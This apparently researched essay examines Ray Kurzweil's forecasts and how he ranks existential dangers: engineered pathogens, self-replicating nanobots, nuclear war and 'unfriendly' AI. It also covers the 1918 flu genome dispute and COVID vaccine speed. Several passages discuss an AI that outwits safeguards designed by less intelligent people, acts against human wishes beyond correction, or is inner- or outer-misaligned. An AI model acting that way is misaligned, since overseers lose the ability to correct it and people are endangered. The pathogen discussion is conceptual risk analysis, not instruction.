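# Which dangers Kurzweil and other advocates of accelerating technology take seriously, and which they dismiss

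## The forecast behind the risk discussion

Ray Kurzweil (born 1948) is an American inventor and writer, known for early work on machines that read text, recognise speech and imitate musical instruments. He works at Google and has published books since the 1980s about where computing will lead. His central forecast is that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves in the first half of this century and will then merge with them.

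In the same books, Kurzweil warns of engineered viruses, self-replicating machines too small to see, and hostile artificial intelligence (AI). He worries much less about some other problems that people expect from fast technical change, such as a permanent gap between those who can afford the new tools and those who cannot, because he thinks progress will solve them. Both views rest on the same theory of how technology develops.

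### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls his theory the law of accelerating returns. It holds that information technologies improve exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself rises. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) attributes this to two feedback loops. First, engineers use the best tools of one generation to design the next, so each step comes sooner than the last. Second, as a technology becomes cheaper and more useful, it attracts more money and people, whose effort raises the growth rate further.

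Every computing technology eventually reaches a limit. For example, nobody can shrink a transistor below a few atoms. Kurzweil expects a new technology to take over and continue the exponential growth in computing power. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth technology, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

A small calculation shows why the shape of the curve matters so much to Kurzweil. Suppose a thousand dollars buys one unit of computing power today.

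| | Today | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear growth (one unit added each year) | 1 | 11 | 21 |
| Doubling every year | 1 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Doubling every sixteen months | 1 | about 181 | 32,768 |

A quantity that doubles every year for twenty years has reached only about a thousandth of its final value after ten. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) blames this slow start for most bad forecasts and gives the human genome as an example. In 1990, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many of them doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. At a constant pace, the job would have taken ten thousand years. If output doubled every year, it would be finished during the fourteenth year.

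Kurzweil also applies the law to technical progress as a whole, where his case is weaker. He estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every ten years, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He appears to get this figure by crediting the first decade with twice the pace of 2000, the second with four times, and so on up to 1,024 times for the tenth, which totals 20,460 years. This somewhat overstates the total, because it gives every decade the speed that it reaches only at its end. A smooth doubling yields about 14,800 years.

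The bigger problem is that the unit, a "year of progress", depends on which milestones one counts, whereas anyone can look up what a calculation cost in 1970. Kurzweil replies that he combined fifteen lists of milestones, compiled by different people and institutions, and found the same acceleration in all of them. This support is weaker than it sounds, because everyone who compiled a list lives near the end of the period it covers, and people tend to remember recent events in finer detail than remote ones.

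Kurzweil's record on computing itself is good, though growth has been slower than he once estimated. In 2001 he wrote that computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, then every two years until 1966, and was by then doubling every year. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) puts the doubling time at about sixteen months and writes that a dollar buys roughly 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the 2005 book came out. That increase is consistent with a sixteen-month doubling time, since it amounts to between thirteen and fourteen doublings in about eighteen years. Doubling every year over the same period would have produced a factor of 262,144.

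The growth has been exponential and very fast, but a doubling time that lengthens from twelve months to sixteen counts against Kurzweil's claim that the rate keeps rising. Another of his figures partly supports the claim. He reports that a dollar buys about 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959, and taking out the growth since 2005 leaves a doubling time of around twenty months for the earlier period. By that calculation there was some acceleration, and his mistake was to overstate the speed around 2000.

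### The dates he has kept and the dates he has moved

Kurzweil's best-known date is 2029, when he expects what he calls strong AI, meaning artificial intelligence at or above the human level. His benchmark is the Turing test, which a machine passes if judges exchanging text messages with it and with people cannot tell which is which. He wants a demanding version of the test, and says the rules he agreed on for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on the outcome are much harder than the usual interpretations.

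In the questions and answers he published with *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil based his forecast of human-level machine intelligence by the end of the 2020s on trends in hardware and software. He estimated that a machine would need about 10 quadrillion ($10^{16}$) calculations per second to match a whole human brain, and he expected that capacity to cost around $1,000 by 2020. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Brain scanners were also improving exponentially, so he thought it conservative to expect working models of every brain region by the mid-2020s.

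The second date is 2045, when Kurzweil expects the Singularity, which he defines as a period of change so fast and so deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He borrows the word from mathematics and physics as a metaphor. He says that growth rates will stay finite, but that unenhanced people will no longer be able to follow events. In 2005 he expected the machine intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In 2024 he described the change instead as people having extended their own minds many millions of times over by 2045.

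In the 2030s, between these two dates, Kurzweil now expects self-improving AI, maturing nanotechnology, and a direct connection between the upper layers of the brain's cortex and computers in the cloud. He used to expect several of these developments earlier. *'Human' machines*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, records his forecast that most people would have neural implants in the 2020s to improve their senses, memory and thinking.

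| Forecast | Earlier date | Date in the 2024 book | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | 2029 (1999 book), end of the 2020s (2005 book) | 2029 | none |
| The Singularity | 2045 (2005 book) | about 2045 | none |
| Brain implants or links that extend the mind | 2020s (1999 book) | 2030s | about ten years later |
| Mature nanotechnology | 2020s (2005 book) | 2030s | about ten years later |
| Biotechnology that defeats major diseases | 2010s (2005 book) | the decade after 2024 | ten years or more later |

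Both of the dates Kurzweil has kept are still in the future, so they have not yet been tested. He moved the others as they approached. Those forecasts concern bodies and matter, where a better design on a computer still has to work chemically and pass clinical trials. In 2005 Kurzweil argued that everything of importance would eventually become information technology and so improve exponentially, but medicine and nanotechnology have been slower to do so than he expected. As a result, nanotechnology no longer matures in the same decade as human-level AI, as it did in his 2005 schedule. In the 2024 schedule the AI comes first, and presumably so do its dangers.

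Kurzweil's overall forecasting record is disputed. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that he marked 89 of his 108 forecasts from the 1999 book as entirely correct by the end of 2009, and calls the scoring "difficult and contentious".

Kurzweil's 2029 date, at least, no longer looks eccentric. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts put human-level machine intelligence at around 2060, and he notes that the consensus on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had come down to 2029 by May 2022. Metaculus (July 2026) shows August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". His date now falls between the two, but these forecasts are not evidence that any machine has passed his version of the Turing test.

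Kurzweil has changed his view of how machines will reach general intelligence more than his view of when. In 2005 he thought engineers would have to work out how the brain produces intelligence. By 2024 he described large language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, which learn from enormous quantities of text, as encouraging steps towards general intelligence. He still sees a similarity to the brain, because he believes deep learning re-creates the powers of the cortex, but engineers did not have to finish a region-by-region model of the brain before building these systems.

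### The vocabulary of danger

Kurzweil treats three technologies as the main sources of both promise and danger: genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he calls GNR. Genetics covers biotechnology in general, including the redesign of genes and cells. Nanotechnology means building things molecule by molecule. The most prominent example in his books is the nanobot, a robot the size of a blood cell that would travel through the body, destroying pathogens and repairing damage. Robotics is a slightly misleading label, because he means strong AI, with or without a mechanical body.

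An existential risk is a danger that could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt. A regime that nobody could ever overthrow might be an existential catastrophe even if it didn't kill everyone. Kurzweil's examples of a possible "existential catastrophe" are a devastating pandemic and a chain reaction of self-replicating machines.

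Misuse is the deliberate use of a technology to cause harm, either as a weapon or as a tool of control. Kurzweil sometimes uses the word for accidents too, but accidents and misuse call for different precautions. A safety rule helps a careful laboratory avoid a leak, but it does not restrain a terrorist who intends the harm.

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. It can happen without anyone intending harm. It is easy to confuse with something Kurzweil forecasts quite cheerfully. In the 2001 essay he wrote that technical progress "will literally get out of our control", and that people would lose the illusion that they could pull the plug. He meant that change would outrun the understanding of anyone who had not merged with the machines, not that the machines would turn on their makers. In the same essay he described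 them as servants who satisfy human needs and desires. A person could accept that change will outrun human understanding and still fear that AI systems will act against human wishes.

### Why the danger comes with the curve

Kurzweil cannot easily hope that laws and habits will keep up with technology, as someone who expects slow progress can. The rapid progress that he expects to bring cures also spreads the means of doing harm. In his standard example, the techniques that researchers use against cancer and heart disease would also let a bioterrorist design a virus that is deadly, spreads easily and stays hidden through a long incubation. He pointed out in 2005 that the tools and knowledge for this were already far more widespread than those for an atomic bomb.

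Falling prices increase the danger. By Kurzweil's figures, reading one base pair of DNA (a single letter of the genetic code) cost ten dollars in 1990 and about a penny in 2005, and the cost of sequencing a whole human genome has since dropped by about 99.997 percent. He also describes a regular pattern in which new technologies at first work badly and only the rich can afford them, and some years later they work well and cost almost nothing. In 2005 he said this took about a decade, and he expected it to take only two or three years by the mid-2020s.

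Kurzweil presents the falling price of technology as good news, citing mobile phones and AIDS drugs. But lower prices also help people who intend harm. If new technologies are becoming affordable faster, as he says, small groups will be able to make dangerous things sooner after well-funded laboratories first can. Defenders get the same cheap tools, and much of his optimism depends on their using them first.

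Kurzweil does not think waiting would avoid the dangers either. He observes that computing grew smoothly through the wars and depressions of the twentieth century, and he compares political opposition to stones in a stream. This is why he usually defended Bill Joy's view that the dangers were feasible, although organisers liked to book the two men as optimist and pessimist. Joy, a computer scientist, had warned in *Wired* magazine in 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could make humanity extinct. Kurzweil did reject Joy's remedy, which was to give up the most dangerous research. But when a Nobel laureate on one panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil replied that a century's worth of progress at the current rate would take only twenty-five years, because the pace was doubling every decade.

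This reasoning has a gap, because the Second World War left most of civilisation standing. The curve's continuation through the war is very little evidence of how it would respond to a disaster that did not, and nobody could have recorded such a case in the historical data. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, presents the law as a claimed proof that the Singularity is inevitable, and some of Kurzweil's language can be read that way, but his position is more conditional. In 2005 he wrote that the Singularity would amplify people's destructive inclinations along with their creativity, and that "its full story has not yet been written". In 2024 he wrote that if people fail to meet the challenges, "our very survival is in question". On the most consistent reading, he regards the arrival of the technologies as close to certain and human survival as likely but not guaranteed.

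### Others who expect acceleration

Many others share Kurzweil's expectation that technology will accelerate, but they disagree about the risks. Eric Drexler, the engineer who made molecular nanotechnology famous in the 1980s, contributed to the dialogues in Kurzweil's 2005 book, and Max More, a philosopher who argues for improving human beings by technical means, checked parts of it before publication. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, set up Singularity University with Kurzweil to teach executives and students about exponential technologies. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has spent decades trying to build a general machine intelligence, and the investor Marc Andreessen has published a manifesto for faster technological growth. The heads of the leading AI laboratories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also expect very rapid progress. Andreessen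 treats much of the alarm about AI as a threat to progress, while Altman and Amodei have publicly warned that the technology they are building could end in catastrophe.

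## How Kurzweil ranks the dangers

Kurzweil's fullest survey of the dangers is chapter 8 of *The Singularity Is Near*. He compares them often enough for a reader to rank them, though he does not number them himself. Engineered pathogens, self-replicating nanobots and hostile AI come at the top. He places possibilities as different as nuclear terrorism and the end of a simulated universe below them, and he usually explains why.

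### The danger he left out of his first book

Kurzweil had been worrying about engineered pathogens for about twenty years by then. When he wrote his first book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, in the mid-1980s, he already believed that a skilled person with fairly ordinary equipment could modify bacteria and viruses to create new diseases. He deliberately left the subject out because he did not want to hear on the radio one day that the people behind a disaster had got the idea from him. Critics then complained that the book dwelt on the benefits of technology and ignored its pitfalls, a criticism Kurzweil later called reasonable.

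Kurzweil felt free to discuss the danger of a new virus in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he wrote in 1997 and 1998, because the film *Outbreak* had already shown a large audience what one might do. He gave an early copy of the manuscript to Bill Joy, whose alarm led him to write the *Wired* article.

Kurzweil's silence in the 1980s probably gave very little protection against governments, since he acknowledges that Soviet scientists were doing this kind of work at the time. It might have kept the idea from a lone reader, and in 2005 he still agreed with Joy that nobody should publish the gene sequences of pathogens on the internet. His silence also shows that a danger's absence from one of his books is poor evidence that he dismissed it.

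### Bostrom's grid

Kurzweil takes his concept of existential risk from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who sorts risks by scope (the size of the group at risk) and intensity (how badly each member would be harmed).

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risks |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |

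Kurzweil uses the word "profound" where Bostrom uses "terminal". Bostrom also treats probability as a third dimension, and considers a risk more serious, other things being equal, if human action can make it much more or less likely. Kurzweil applies both ideas but gives no probabilities of his own, reporting only other people's estimates of the chance of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put it at between 33 and 50 percent during the Cuban missile crisis, and the mathematician John von Neumann had earlier put it close to 100 percent.

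The grid explains why Kurzweil separates nuclear war from nuclear terrorism. He thinks only an all-out nuclear missile war between the United States and Russia could kill everyone. The threat of retaliation would not deter a terrorist who expected to die, and a terrorist's bomb could destroy a city, but the rest of humanity would survive.

The materials for an atomic bomb are also hard to get. In 2000 a fifteen-year-old named Nate Ciccolo built a disturbingly accurate papier-mâché model of one for a school science project. He had found 563 web pages on bomb design, but he had no plutonium. A pathogen replicates once released, which is why Kurzweil thinks one could destroy civilisation in days or weeks.

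*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in *Calamity Theory*, a book critical of this way of thinking, objects that the grid makes genocide a lesser category of risk by definition, since it destroys one people and not the whole species. The objection is fair if a reader takes the grid as a guide to how much each harm matters. Kurzweil mostly uses it to decide which dangers could end humanity, and he doesn't neglect the local ones. The defences he proposes include pre-emptive action against terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, which is more drastic than anything he proposes against asteroids.

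### The order and his reasons

The table reconstructs the ranking from Kurzweil's comparisons in 2005.

| Danger | Where Kurzweil places it | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Unfriendly" strong AI | Existential, and the most serious | Greater intelligence will always find a way round safeguards that lesser intelligence designed |
| Self-replicating nanobots | Existential, and worse than pathogens | They would be far stronger, faster and more intelligent than living things |
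| Engineered pathogens | "Debatably" existential, and the most urgent | The tools exist, and a designer could combine easy spread, long incubation and near-total lethality |
| All-out nuclear war | Existential, since the mid-twentieth century | Enough hydrogen bombs remain to kill everyone |
| Nuclear terrorism and proliferation | Grave but not existential | The destruction would be local |
| Natural epidemics such as SARS | Grave but not necessarily existential | Most victims of SARS survived, and health authorities contained it |
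| Surveillance and mind control by nanobots | Serious but not existential | People will devise countermeasures |
| Particle accelerator disaster | Low | Nobody is likely to stumble on the exact conditions |
| Shutdown of a simulated universe | Low | The only available precaution is something people should do anyway |
| Asteroid or comet impact | Low | Large impacts are rare, and technology will soon prevent them |
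| Hostile aliens | Low | Humanity is probably alone in the universe |
| Lasting totalitarian rule | Unlikely | Decentralised communication favours democracy |
| Broad relinquishment | A danger in itself | It would prolong suffering and drive research underground |

The top three rows are in order of severity. In 2005 Kurzweil ranked their urgency in the reverse order, because biotechnology was already available while nanobots and strong AI were still decades away. He therefore wanted most of the spending on defence to go to antiviral medicine, and he urged Congress to invest tens of billions of dollars a year.

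He also doesn't give the most severe dangers the most attention in the chapter. He works out how many copies of a nanobot it would take to consume all living matter, how many hours the copying would take, and how an attacker might quietly spread the machines beforehand. The *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* finds it "puzzling" that the same part of the book has dangerous scenarios for genetic engineering and nanobots but none for AI. In the book's table of contents, the pages on dangers begin at 397, but "unfriendly" AI gets its own heading only in a later part of the chapter, on defensive technologies.

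Kurzweil has a partial excuse for not giving a detailed story. He ranks AI highest because people cannot foresee how a more intelligent opponent would get past their defences, and a detailed story would add little to that argument. But he could still have described what might make an AI hostile, or what people would notice early on. Without such an account, readers would find the danger he ranks highest the hardest to recognise.

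### Why he sets the other risks aside

Kurzweil dismisses some risks as improbable, and he argues this most carefully for particle accelerators. The fear is that very high-energy collisions might start a chain reaction that breaks apart every atom in this part of the galaxy, or create a black hole that draws in the solar system.

Kurzweil doesn't dismiss the danger that a physics experiment could accidentally set off a reaction more violent than a hydrogen bomb. Dynamite gets its energy from molecules. The atomic bomb, which works on the nuclei of large atoms, is tens of thousands of times more powerful, and the hydrogen bomb, which works on those of small atoms, is thousands of times more powerful again. He concludes that a still more violent reaction at a smaller scale is plausible. However, an atomic bomb takes a precise arrangement of materials and a long engineering project, so he thinks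 physicists are very unlikely to set off something worse by accident. He still wants them to analyse the risk before each new class of experiment.

Kurzweil (2006) makes a similar argument in *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril*, where he plays down accidents with nanotechnology on the grounds that it is very hard to make something deadly on a massive scale by mistake. This argument is weaker for biology, and the 2005 chapter contains the counterexample. In 2001, researchers in Australia modified the mousepox virus and inadvertently made the mousepox vaccine useless against it. A virus can already spread, so a small change can make it much more dangerous even if no one set out to build a weapon.

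Bostrom and others have raised the possibility that our world is a simulation running on someone's computer, and that its owner might switch it off. Kurzweil suggests that the best protection is to stay interesting to whoever is watching, and that a successful Singularity would be about as interesting as anything could be. His main point is that this risk requires no separate response, because people already have every reason to want that outcome.

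The conclusion seems right, but the advice is weaker than he makes it sound, because he also suggests that the purpose of the simulation may be to produce a Singularity. If so, the observers might turn the simulation off as soon as it reaches one, since they would have their result.

Kurzweil expects technology to deal with asteroids. In 2005 he thought that within one or two decades people would certainly be able to destroy an incoming asteroid, and he saw no large one on the way. He also expects nanotechnology to reverse environmental damage and falling prices to close the gap between rich and poor.

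Kurzweil also classes nanobot surveillance as a non-existential danger, which looks wrong. He imagines a government, an extremist group or a clever individual putting trillions of undetectable devices into a population's food or water, where they could monitor and even control people's thoughts. He expects countersurveillance to deal with them. But a worldwide government with that power might never fall, which would make this an existential risk too. Kurzweil can rank the danger lower only because he has separately judged lasting totalitarian rule unlikely. He bases that judgement on the effects of fax machines, personal computers and the internet, which could not read or alter people's thoughts.

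Kurzweil also expects technology to end the threat from engineered pathogens, yet he ranks that threat near the top. The difference is that large asteroids arrive so rarely that a defence built within twenty years will almost certainly be ready for the next one, whereas a terrorist can release a virus before the cure exists. If technology will eventually end both threats, their ranking depends on how likely each is to strike in any one year and how long people must wait for a defence.

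### The chain of closing windows

Kurzweil describes the danger from engineered viruses as a window of opportunity for people who mean harm. It opened in the 1980s, and he expected it to close in the 2020s, when nanobots would provide fully effective protection against viruses. Self-replicating nanobots would then open a more dangerous window, which he expected strong AI to close by keeping defenders ahead of attackers. Strong AI would be the greatest danger of all, and he names nothing that would close its window.

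One can turn this into a rough measure of exposure:

$$\text{exposure time} = \text{date of defence} - \text{date of danger}$$

For pathogens, taking the middle of each decade gives a gap of 40 years (2025 − 1985). Since Kurzweil names only decades, the gap could be anywhere from 31 to 49 years. His later date for mature nanotechnology, in the 2030s, adds another decade if nanobots are still the defence. The table uses his date of 2029 for strong AI.

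| Danger | Defence he names in 2005 | Exposure on his 2005 dates | Exposure on his 2024 dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens (from the 1980s) | Antiviral technology based on nanobots | About 40 years | About 50 years |
| Self-replicating nanobots (from the 2020s, later the 2030s) | Strong AI | Under 10 years | None, because the AI comes first |
| Strong AI (from 2029) | None | No end date | No end date |

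Delaying the nanobots therefore leaves people exposed to engineered pathogens for longer, but it also means they already have strong AI to help them by the time they face rogue nanobots.

That second result depends on the AI being willing to help. Kurzweil ends the chapter with an imaginary conversation in which he predicts that strong AI will protect people from malevolent nanotechnology. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, answers, "Assuming it's on our side." Kurzweil's only reply is "Indeed." The nanobot defence has a similar weakness. When the imaginary Charles Darwin points out that a hacker could reprogram the protective nanobots to copy themselves without end, Kurzweil concedes this is possible. Each defence works only if people have kept it from becoming the next danger, so a failure with AI would again expose people to the dangers ranked below it.

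The length of a window matters because small yearly risks add up. If, for illustration, the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic were 1 percent a year, the total chance would be $1 - 0.99^{40}$, or about 33 percent, over forty years and just under 40 percent over fifty. If a window never closes, the total keeps climbing towards certainty unless the yearly risk keeps falling. In the case of AI, then, Kurzweil can't rely on the dangerous period ending, and AI has to keep getting safer for as long as it exists.

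In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that there would be no absolute protection against strong AI. He called his strategy, fostering good values in society so that AI would absorb them, vague and "certainly not foolproof". In the 2006 article he went through the same chain of defences, called hostile AI the most daunting challenge, and said people could do little against a more intelligent system bent on destroying them.

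The dangers in Kurzweil's sequence also overlap. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that dealing with existential risks one hazard at a time is too narrow, because problems that look minor on their own can together contribute to a catastrophe. Kurzweil's scheme is open to this criticism because he links the hazards mainly as cures for one another. On his 2024 dates, human-level AI arrives before the period of danger from pathogens ends. For some years people would face both, and someone could use the AI to design a pathogen.

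### What changed in the 2024 book

Kurzweil returned to the subject in the "Peril" chapter of *The Singularity Is Nearer*. A review from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, lists four technologies he treats as major perils: nuclear weapons, synthetic biology (the design and construction of new biological systems), nanotechnology and AI. The last three are GNR under newer names. In 2005 he discussed nuclear war as an older existential risk but called GNR his primary concern, so nuclear weapons are now more prominent.

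Nuclear arsenals have shrunk by about 85 percent, from 64,449 active warheads in 1986 to about 9,440, according to the review. Kurzweil hopes that AI will reduce the danger of nuclear war further, through command systems that are less likely to start one because of a faulty sensor.

The Cato reviewer objects that Kurzweil does not address the risk of an advanced AI starting a nuclear war itself. Kurzweil (2024) comes close to it in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay adapted from the book, when he asks how much discretion an AI should have if people authorise it to stop an incoming nuclear attack. He points out that a system general enough to succeed could also be used to attack. He worries mainly about what people would do with such a system, but the question of discretion applies equally to what the system might do by itself.

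He also takes encouragement from the absence of nuclear war, which most people around him thought almost inevitable when he was growing up. He sees it as a sign that people can handle biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI responsibly too. This is weak evidence. If Kennedy's estimate was right, the missile crisis had between a 50 and a 67 percent chance of ending without a nuclear war, so the peaceful outcome required only moderate luck. The comparison also leaves out the scarcity of plutonium, which meant that only a few governments had to show restraint with hydrogen bombs. By Kurzweil's own account, however, a routine college laboratory has had the means to make a dangerous pathogen since the 1980s.

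Kurzweil's treatment of AI has changed most. In 2005 he wrote mainly of "unfriendly" AI and said little about how a system might become unfriendly. According to the Cato review, he now divides the danger into misuse and two kinds of misalignment. Outer misalignment means people's instructions to an AI do not match what they want. Inner misalignment means the AI learns undesirable ways of pursuing its goal. He also warns in the essay that military powers have strong incentives to race for superintelligent AI, and that a race would make misuse more likely and tempt developers to neglect safety.

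Kurzweil's view of the remedy has also changed a little. In 2005 he said that no purely technical strategy was workable against a greater intelligence. In 2024 he called technical research on "eliciting latent knowledge" promising. This research aims to make an AI report everything relevant it knows instead of what it expects the questioner to like. But he still thinks people will be unable to fully understand most of a superintelligent system's decisions.

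Kurzweil also repeats, in nearly the same words, his argument that AI will reflect human values because it will develop step by step in a free market and become part of us. He presented this as his belief in 2005 but calls it "one hopeful argument" in 2024, which sounds less confident. He still gives no date by which the danger from AI will be over.

The review describes a defence against pathogens that does not have to wait for nanobots. Kurzweil wants a rapid response system that would sequence a new virus in about a day and then use AI to design medical countermeasures quickly. If this worked well enough, the window could close before the 2030s, removing the extra decade of exposure. But people would still have to detect the outbreak in time and, after the design was ready, test, manufacture and distribute the countermeasure. A virus with a long incubation period could spread widely before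 anyone knew there was something to sequence.

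## Engineered pathogens

Kurzweil treats an engineered virus as the most urgent danger because he thinks people can already make one. In 2005 he wrote that the means to do so had existed in a routine college laboratory since the 1980s. He had been more cautious in *Promise and Peril* (2000), where he wrote that the means to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb "will soon exist" in such a laboratory.

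If the 1980s date is right, many people have been able to engineer a dangerous pathogen for decades, and none of them has caused a catastrophe. Either very few people want to, or equipment matters less than Kurzweil suggests. He was thinking of people trained in genetic engineering, and laboratory skill doesn't spread over the internet as easily as information does.

At a public debate ten weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Kurzweil agreed that terrorists or hostile governments were bound to abuse the new technologies. In *Are We Becoming an Endangered Species?*, Kurzweil (2001) proposed a research programme on defences with a budget equal to those of the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, which fund much of the basic science and medical research in the United States.

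### Easy spread, long incubation and high lethality

Kurzweil's worst case is a virus that spreads easily, has a long incubation period and kills nearly everyone it infects. Natural viruses rarely have all three properties. Colds and flu spread easily but kill a small share of patients, while HIV is deadly without treatment but much harder to catch. Smallpox is both contagious and deadly, but it has been around long enough for people to develop a vaccine.

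Kurzweil thinks people have survived natural epidemics partly because they descend from survivors of earlier ones, and partly because sexual reproduction keeps the population genetically varied, so any one virus affects people differently. Bubonic plague, for example, killed about a third of Europeans. An engineered virus could be new to everyone, and there might be no vaccine.

A long incubation matters because an epidemic grows exponentially while nobody is looking for it. Suppose each infected person infects three others five days after catching the virus. If the first patient falls ill on day 5, only four people have the virus by then. If the first patient falls ill on day 30, the virus has gone through six rounds of infection:

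$$1 + 3 + 3^2 + 3^3 + 3^4 + 3^5 + 3^6 = 1{,}093$$

This only works if people can pass the virus on while they still feel well. A virus that stayed hidden for a month but spread only from visibly sick patients would be far easier to contain.

Kurzweil's argument is weakest on whether anyone could combine all these properties in one virus. He shows that each property exists somewhere in nature and that genetic engineers can alter viruses, but he gives no example of a virus with all of them. A change that makes a virus deadlier could also make it spread less, for instance by making people too sick to go out and infect others. Combining the properties may be possible, but would probably take much more skill than making a single change.

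### The evidence he had in 2005

Kurzweil took his estimate of the possible death toll from Dark Winter, a 2001 war game that Johns Hopkins University helped to run. According to the exercise, an attack with ordinary smallpox in three American cities could kill a million people. He added that a virus engineered to defeat the vaccine could do much worse.

The estimate depends heavily on how fast smallpox spreads. The exercise assumed that each patient would infect about ten others, so one case would lead to 10,000 new cases in the fourth round of infection. If each patient infected three others, the fourth round would have only 81. The exercise also assumed that the attackers had smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories. A million deaths would be a terrible disaster but would not come close to ending humanity.

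The Australian mousepox accident, in which researchers added a gene that altered the immune response, is better evidence that a laboratory change can defeat a vaccine. Kurzweil wrote that the smallpox vaccine "would not be effective" against genetically modified smallpox. The experiment gives good reason to fear that result but doesn't establish it, because it involved one virus in mice and nobody has tested this in humans.

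Kurzweil found the response to SARS in 2003 encouraging. SARS was a new lung disease with a death rate of 14 to 20 percent, by the estimates he cites. Health authorities contained it with both old methods, such as quarantine and face masks, and new ones. Researchers sequenced the virus in 31 days, compared with fifteen years for HIV by his account. This speed let them quickly develop a test to identify carriers.

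Both figures exaggerate the improvement. Laboratories published the genome of HIV in 1985, less than four years after doctors first described AIDS. The 31 days for SARS are counted from the World Health Organization's global alert in March 2003, but the first cases had appeared in southern China the previous November. Sequencing had still become much faster, and by 2003 it took less time than noticing that there was a new virus to sequence.

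SARS was also easier to contain than the virus Kurzweil fears would be. By his own description, it did not spread easily through the air, symptoms appeared within two weeks, and most patients recovered. Success against SARS is therefore weak evidence that we could stop an engineered virus that spreads for a month before causing symptoms.

In 2014, Kurzweil was still fairly confident about biology's safety record. In his Time essay *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, he praised the guidelines that came out of a 1975 conference of biologists at Asilomar, California, and said there had been no significant problems in the 39 years since. That record is evidence that careful scientists can avoid accidents. It is much weaker evidence about terrorists, because they have no reason to follow the guidelines and because far fewer people had the tools for most of those years.

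### The quarrel over the 1918 flu genome

In October 2005, scientists announced that they had reconstructed the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. The US Department of Health and Human Services put its full genome in GenBank, a public database. Within days Kurzweil called for the genome to be removed, as KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005) reported. He and Bill Joy then wrote an article for the *New York Times*.

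In *A recipe for destruction*, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome "extremely foolish". They compared it to publishing an exact design for an atomic bomb and argued that the genome was more dangerous, because making a virus doesn't require a rare material such as plutonium. They also thought the virus could kill more people, since an atomic bomb in a modern city might kill a million, whereas a deadly and highly contagious virus could kill tens of millions, or hundreds of millions by some estimates.

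Supporters of publication said the genome would help scientists everywhere detect and prevent future pandemics. The journal *Science* had made the genome's release a condition of printing the research. Kurzweil and Joy thought scientists could get most of the benefit more safely by publishing specific findings about why the virus was so deadly and sharing the complete genome only with researchers who gave security assurances. They also wanted international agreements on such publications and "a new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against natural and engineered viruses.

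Bouphonia's *Ray Kurzweil* (2005), a personal blog post, objected that bomb designs were already easy to find and that pandemic flu makes a poor weapon. The first point is true, and Kurzweil had described the hundreds of web pages himself, but that point doesn't answer the argument about plutonium.

The second point is stronger. A government would hesitate to release a virus that would soon reach its own citizens. A group that wanted to kill as many people as possible, the kind of attacker Kurzweil worries about, might not care. But the 1918 virus might have killed a smaller share of people in 2005 than in 1918, because many had some immunity from related strains. The article's highest estimates are for a deadly, contagious virus in general, so they may be too high for the 1918 virus.

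Kurzweil and Joy's argument has become more important as more people have learned to build viruses. In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, an interviewee estimates that at least 30,000 people can assemble an influenza virus from scratch. Anyone who identified and published a new flu virus capable of causing a pandemic would give them all access to something as lethal as a nuclear weapon. The interviewee says nobody yet knows of a virus that would start a new pandemic if released. If that is right, keeping such a discovery secret would protect people far more than removing the 1918 genome would have, because that genome, as Kurzweil and Joy admitted, was already public.

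The advocates' hopes for defence have been only partly fulfilled. In 2005 Kurzweil thought RNA interference, a way of switching off chosen genes, could soon yield drugs against many viruses. Doctors now use it to treat some inherited diseases, but it has not produced a general defence against viruses. The most important new tool in the COVID-19 pandemic was the mRNA vaccine, which uses RNA in a different way.

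### How fast people can answer a new virus

According to Poste's (2024) lecture slides on biosecurity, COVID-19 had killed about 7 million people out of 700 million recorded cases by early 2024, or about 1 percent. Kurzweil nevertheless draws an encouraging lesson from how quickly the vaccines arrived.

*How AI Supercharges Drug Research*, an excerpt from Kurzweil's 2024 book, describes how the American biotechnology company Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of Chinese authorities releasing the virus's genetic sequence on January 11, 2020. Kurzweil credits machine-learning tools for this speed and calls their use by far the most important application of AI to medicine that year. Vaccines had typically taken five to ten years to develop, and he concludes that the faster development saved millions of lives.

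The table adds the date on which American regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use.

| Step | Date in 2020 | Days since the sequence came out |
|---|---|---|
| Moderna designs the vaccine | January 13 | 2 |
| Moderna makes the first batch for trials | February 7 | 27 |
| The batch goes to the NIH | February 24 | 44 |
| The first volunteer gets a dose | March 16 | 65 |
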